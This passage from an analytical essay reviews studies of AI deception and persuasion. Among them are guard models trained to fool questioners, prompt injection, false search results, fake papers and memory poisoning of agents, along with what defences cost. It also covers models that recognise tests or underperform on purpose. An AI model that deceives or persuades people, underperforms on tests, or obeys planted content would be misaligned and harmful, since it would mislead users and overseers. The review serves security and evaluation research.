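| Guard | Fooled questioners with some prior knowledge | Fooled all questioners | Correct about prior knowledge |
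|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to mislead | 4% | 37% | not measured |
| Instructions to consider the questioner's beliefs and mislead | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Trained to fool | 34% | 47% | 49% |
| Trained to estimate knowledge | 41% | 44% | 53% |
| Trained for both | 42% | 51% | 59% |

Each kind of training improved both abilities. A guard that got no reward for fooling anyone became about three times as good at fooling questioners who had prior knowledge, which is good evidence that knowing what the victim knows helps. The guard trained for both did slightly better, but the difference is within the variation between training runs.

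The simplest guard's results show that knowing what questioners believe matters when they have some prior knowledge. About two thirds of them did, and the guard fooled 4% of that group, so to fool 37% overall it must have fooled nearly all the others. It could tell those others almost anything plausible without knowing what they believed. *Modelling Deception* made a similar point about poker, where Bob needs a model of Alice partly because she has other sources of information.

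The link between a guard's knowledge of its questioner and its success weakened when Xiao and colleagues tested the guards against three tougher questioners they had not trained against. One cross-examined the guard, another had hints about deceptive tactics, and the third also pretended to know things it didn't. On average, the guard trained only to fool succeeded against 40% of the questioners with prior knowledge, and the other two trained guards succeeded against about 35%. When facing the bluffing questioner, the guard trained only to fool became less accurate at estimating what the questioner knew, falling from 49% to 35%. Yet it fooled that questioner 46% of the time, more often than it had fooled the ordinary one.

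Xiao and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.92 between the two abilities across the guards they compared. Much of that correlation could reflect the difference between trained and untrained guards, since training improved both abilities. The knowledge they measured is also modest, since a guard only needs to know which of a few facts the questioner has and can find out by asking a well-chosen question.

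### Persuading people in conversation

An AI system trying to persuade someone could use a model of that person built from their age, politics or personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether this helps. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments with nearly 77,000 people that personalisation had only small effects, and that filling the AI's answers with facts mattered more.

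General skill at persuasion can still be very effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved participants, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, and how many points further AI moved them.

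| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and reviewed what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments reliably beat the AI.

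The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead vanished, which suggests that it did not understand its audience better than the debaters did. The AI could still respond to what people wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do as well without any information about them.

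AI also influenced behaviour. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children.

All these figures are averages, which are useful to a campaign but not to someone who has to steer one particular person. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a fifth of people moved by 65 and the rest not at all. The AI was the best persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but only 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

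How much this matters depends on how many people the adversary can try and whose agreement it needs. An adversary with an independent 48% chance of getting each of ten people to agree would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one, a 48% chance of getting a particular one, and less than a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten.

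## Language-model agents in environments that attackers control, from 2023

Someone can influence an AI agent by changing a page that the agent will read later, whereas the AI that beat champion debaters had to talk to the people it persuaded. Such an agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next.

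An agent usually does well to believe what it reads about its environment. Most pages and files are accurate, and a model that looks things up invents fewer answers than one that relies on memory. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, call the result a grounding paradox, because the same deference to outside sources exposes the agent to anyone who controls one of them. If one page in a thousand is false, an agent that believes every page will seldom be wrong. But an attacker who puts the false page where the agent will look for a particular answer can make it wrong about that answer every time.

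A source can mislead an agent in two ways. It can contain false information, such as a wrong price, which the agent then uses in its task. Or it can contain an instruction meant for the agent, such as to send a file to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the source as one long text, separated only by markers, so it may obey the source as if the user had written it. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this second attack, indirect prompt injection, in 2023. An agent could in principle ignore every instruction on a web page, but it can't ignore all the information there and still be useful.

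### False passages and invented papers

Zhan and colleagues studied false information by putting an attacker between the agent and its tools. The attacker could change what a tool returned, but couldn't see the agent's instructions or the model's internals.

In the first kind of attack, the agent had to judge whether a claim was true after a search that returned ten passages. Without an attack, five models gave the wrong verdict 7.9% of the time on average. One false passage among the ten raised this to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%. These figures leave out cases in which the agent declined to judge. An attacker therefore gained little by controlling more than three of the ten passages. False passages in the plain style of a news agency misled the agents more often than formal ones full of citations (54.8% versus 42.4%).

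Wording could also lead the agents to reject true claims. They rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased cautiously, with words such as "results suggest", and 6.8% of the same claims phrased confidently. But the percentages for the individual models imply only about ten wrong rejections with cautious phrasing and five with confident phrasing, too few to be sure of the effect.

The second kind of attack diverted the agent to invented papers, without requiring it to believe anything false about its subject. The agent had to review the research on a topic by following references among nearly 10,000 real papers, to which the attacker added fakes that referred only to other fakes. Once an agent had opened one, most of the models spent between 43% and 73% of their lookups on fakes. Less than 1% of runs returned to the fakes more than once. Crude fakes, from journals that don't exist, drew in the agents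 in 26% of runs, compared with 55% for the most convincing ones.

Zhan and colleagues later repeated both attacks on five newer models. In the table, half the passages are false.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that opened a fake paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% |
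| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 71% |

Llama's 6% is misleading because the model hardly used its tools. It opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it reached a fake paper in 7 of those 8. Among runs in which a model opened a paper and followed a reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened a fake paper 51% of the time, and the other three older models did so at least 95% of the time.

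The results of Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its resistance to the other. Qwen3.5 was average at judging claims but opened a fake paper in 99% of runs. The newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts than the older ones (42.5% on average, down from 58.4%) but were no better at avoiding fake papers. Zhan and colleagues tried to predict the success of each kind of attack with a formula fitted to the other, and the predictions scored 0.55 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also claim that resisting one kind of attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other, but their results don't support this. Among the older models that used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks. Among the newer models, the two that gave the fewest wrong verdicts also opened fake papers least often.

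The attacker knew what the agent was looking for but did not need to understand how any particular agent thinks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often escaped the attack because it noticed that papers it expected to find were missing and relied on what it already knew.

### What the agent can check for itself

An agent without such independent knowledge is much easier to mislead. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that look for weaknesses in software and consult articles by other people. The researchers planted articles that each contained a false claim but no instructions and took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

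The agents rejected claims that they could check against the code in front of them. They generally accepted claims about how software they couldn't see behaved, and changed their plans to fit. A newer model rejected some claims that an older one had accepted, because it knew more about the software.

Park and colleagues found the same pattern with 11 real software flaws. The newer model rejected all three false claims about well-documented flaws and accepted seven of the eight about flaws that became public after its training. Park and colleagues classified the claims partly by whether agents had adopted them, so the match between type of claim and result is weaker evidence than it looks, but the contrast between old and recent flaws doesn't depend on that classification.

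None of the agents ran the extra tests that might have exposed the false claims. The attacker largely controlled what evidence they saw. To mislead them, an attacker had to know what they could check, which is easier to find out than how they reason.

### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the task

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested which kind of knowledge most helps an attacker steer an agent to a particular action. Each of their 80 test cases paired an ordinary task, such as checking a calendar, with an action the attacker wanted, such as sending a certain email. An attack succeeded only if the agent took that action.

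Some attackers could read the target model's internals and used them to adjust a string of characters step by step. Others could only query the target, and had a second language model write an instruction, observe the response and try again. Hofer and colleagues also varied what the attackers knew about the task. Some knew the details of each task and prepared a separate text for it. The rest prepared a single text on 18 sample pairings and used it everywhere.

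| Target | Method | Success when the attacker knew the task | Success with one text for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Model's internals | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Queries, with GPT-5 writing | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Queries, with GPT-5 mini writing | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | Queries, with GPT-5 writing | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | Queries, with GPT-5 mini writing | 2.8% | 0.4% |

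The attackers who could read the internals did worse, but they also used a different search method. A cleaner comparison kept that method and replaced its guidance from the internals with random choices. On two of the four types of task, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the guided version about 25%. So the internals didn't help this method, though a better method might exploit them, as the adversaries in Casper and colleagues' football games did.

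Knowing the task made almost no difference when GPT-5 wrote the attacks, but it more than tripled the success rate against Qwen3-4B when the weaker GPT-5 mini wrote them. In these experiments, knowing the task mattered more than knowing the model, but mainly by making up for an attacker's lack of skill. Even the attackers who didn't know the task knew which tools the agent had and how its software arranged messages. Their sample tasks came from three of the four areas that Hofer and colleagues tested, and against GPT-5 the general attack text never worked in the fourth area, travel booking.

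The general text has one advantage that averages don't show. Over several attempts, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairings with GPT-5, compared with about 14% for texts written for each task. An attacker who needs only one success among many possible targets might prefer it.

Attackers who couldn't query their target did far worse. Hofer and colleagues took character strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. They succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the drop reflects GPT-5's general resistance, since even attackers who could query it succeeded less than 5% of the time. Attacks transferred much more easily between image classifiers of different designs.

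Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that merely claimed authority, but GPT-5 usually ignored such text. The few attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the document it was reading and presented the harmful action as a step in the user's task. Such attacks work partly by giving false information about what the task requires, so a rule against obeying instructions in documents may not prevent them. GPT-5 often stopped even attacks of this kind by asking its user for more details before acting.

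### Planting a memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions also tends to trust those notes. If it copies a false statement from a web page into them, it may act on the statement weeks later, when the page is no longer in view. The attack works only if the agent stores the statement, retrieves it when a relevant question comes up, and relies on it. The attacker has no control over the notes once the statement is stored.

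Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, studied an attacker who can neither query the victim nor inspect it. The attacker builds local copies of agents from publicly available software, fills their memories with harmless notes, and revises the false text until it passes all three steps. The victim then encounters the finished text while using a tool. When the attacker's copy had the same components as the victim, the attack succeeded in an average of 73.4% of cases across 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. Without the planted text, the victims did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases.

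The copies reproduced the victim's software but not its memories. To find out how much a mismatch in the software would weaken the attack, Zang and colleagues prepared texts on three local set-ups at a time and tested those texts on other set-ups. The embedding model in the table measures how closely a stored note resembles a question.

| Components that differed from the attacker's copies | Success on the copied set-ups | Success on set-ups with only new components |
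|---|---|---|
| Agent software and memory system | 71–72% | 63–64% |
| Language model and embedding model | 71–74% | 73–74% |
| All four | 71–73% | 58–64% |

Having the wrong components lowered the attacker's success rate by at most 15 percentage points. A stricter standard for when to stop revising fitted the text more closely to the local copies, which raised success from 73% to 91% on a victim that matched the attacker's copy but lowered it from 67–69% to 46–58% on victims that didn't. With a looser standard, success was below 40% on every victim.

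The copies were useful because they showed the attacker where each attempt failed. When the attacker learned only whether the whole attack had worked, the success rate against a matching victim was 43%. A detailed model of a typical agent therefore helped a lot, even though it wasn't a model of the victim.

This attack transferred much better than Hofer and colleagues' character strings. Zang and colleagues prepared readable text on several set-ups that ran large recent models, while the strings came from one small model and were mostly meaningless to a reader. But the two studies also measured different things. Zang and colleagues' success rates cover only victims that had already read the planted text, usually as one of three items that a tool returned. Success fell to about 50% when the tool returned ten items. The attacker also knew the subject of the later question, though not its wording.

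### How much trial and error adds, and how long a false memory lasts

An attacker who can see what an agent stores can succeed even more often at the first step, getting a false memory stored. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had one language model write texts meant to plant a false memory about the user, while another reviewed the failures and suggested changes. When GPT-5.4 managed its own memory, it stored the false memory 99.4% of the time with the resulting text, compared with 3% for an existing attack that used a fake customer review.

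Vulnerability varied widely across other models and set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, but only 6.5% of those meant to change how it used its tools. GPT-5.5 was much less vulnerable when it ran with instructions and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. An attacker may therefore need to know about the software around a model as well as the model itself.

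A false memory has the most effect when a later conversation or task is on a related subject. Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories where the models could see them and started new conversations. The memories influenced 42% to 85% of conversations on related subjects, depending on the model, but at most 6% of those on unrelated ones. When the models carried out tasks instead, the memories influenced 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

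In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted text through five memory systems while the agent went on to other tasks. They had tuned the text on practice runs with the same language model. When all the tasks were of one type, such as banking, the text affected between 9% and 46% of the later ones. Some agents acted on the false memory and then recorded that they had done so, which gave the false memory more support the next time. The text also worked on three other language models without further tuning.

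The attacker's text had much less influence when the memory was already well used. When the agent had stored about 48 harmless conversations and its tasks were of several types, the text affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks. It affected none in the memory system that had earlier had the worst result, 46%. Even a low rate per task can add up over many tasks. In the system with the 5% rate, where each run had about 21 later tasks, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs.

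These figures are compatible with the much higher ones that Zang and colleagues found in memories with 1,000 harmless notes, because they asked only about the subject that the attacker had prepared for, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task. An attacker who can guess what a user will ask about needs the agent to retrieve the false memory only when that subject comes up.

### What the defences cost

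Zhan and colleagues tried two simple defences: removing statistically unusual text and instructing the agent to examine tool results critically. Separately or together, these defences stopped the invented papers completely and reduced the success rate of false passages from 41% to between 14% and 22%. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack fell from 83% to between 48% and 58%.

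Whether it is worth telling the agent to be critical depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker plants false passages in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, the instruction would prevent about three successful attacks and cause about 290 ordinary tasks to fail. It would be worthwhile only if one successful attack did at least as much harm as roughly a hundred failed tasks.

A narrower instruction may have fewer drawbacks. Park and colleagues told their agents to separate claims they could check from claims they couldn't. The agents then almost never adopted the false claim in five test cases where they had always adopted it before. This worked because the agents could check the claims against the program's own code. Without other evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but can't help it determine what is true. Similarly, comparing several sources helped when an accurate article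 existed, but an attacker who writes first about a new subject may be the only source.

Pulipaka and colleagues automatically generated instructions to stop agents from storing false memories planted in documents. With the best instructions, GPT-5.4 stored none of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Kimi K2.6 stored 6%. The models still saved memories when users asked them to. But when the attacker could see the form of the instructions and retune the planted text, Kimi K2.6 stored 65% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still stored none. As with the Go programs, a defence that works against a fixed attack can fail when the attacker adapts to it.

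Zang and colleagues' attacker did not know what defences the victim had and never adapted to them. Even so, eight defences only reduced the attack's success rate from 67–73% to 41–66%. A filter for statistically unusual text had little effect, presumably because the planted text read normally. The most effective defence looked for contradictions among the stored memories and resolved them, reducing the success rate to 41–48%. This defence can help only if the memory already holds a genuine note on the same subject.

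Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They found that no type of defence was strong in every respect, and that stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run. They also found that most attacks succeed without access to the model's internals.

### Testers who stage an environment

Developers and government institutes also control a model's environment when they test it. To find out what the model would do in a real situation, they may invent a company, its emails and an opportunity to do harm. If the model infers that the situation may be a test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, making the result misleading.

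Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Business Standard's account of the company's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's ways of measuring this are imperfect, and it thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

A model can suspect most tests without being able to tell them from real use. Suppose half of the situations a model meets are tests, and it suspects a test in 95% of those tests. If it also suspects a test in 5% of real situations, its suspicions are right 95% of the time. If it does so in 90% of real situations, they are right only 51% of the time. The test would still be informative in the second case, because the model would be nearly as suspicious in real use. Testers therefore need a model to be about as suspicious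 in a test as in real use, but it doesn't have to be certain that the test environment is real. They have to measure its suspicion in both settings to compare them.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example to avoid closer monitoring. Monitoring a model in use might catch what a test missed, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, but it also uses other kinds of evidence.

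A tester has to be more convincing than most attackers. An attacker usually changes one page or one tool result and leaves everything else the agent sees real, while a tester who invents a whole company has to keep its emails, files and dates consistent, and one mistake may reveal the test. An attacker can also tolerate failures. Crude fake papers that lured a quarter of Zhan and colleagues' agents would be good enough for many attackers, but a test that fooled only a quarter of models would be nearly useless. Using real transcripts reduces this difference because the tester has less to invent.

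An agent that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily safe from an attacker. It may doubt a search result but have no way to check it. An attacker could even exploit the suspicion by making a real environment look like a test, so that the agent believes its actions have no real consequences. The message in Christiano's thought experiment relies on a similar doubt.
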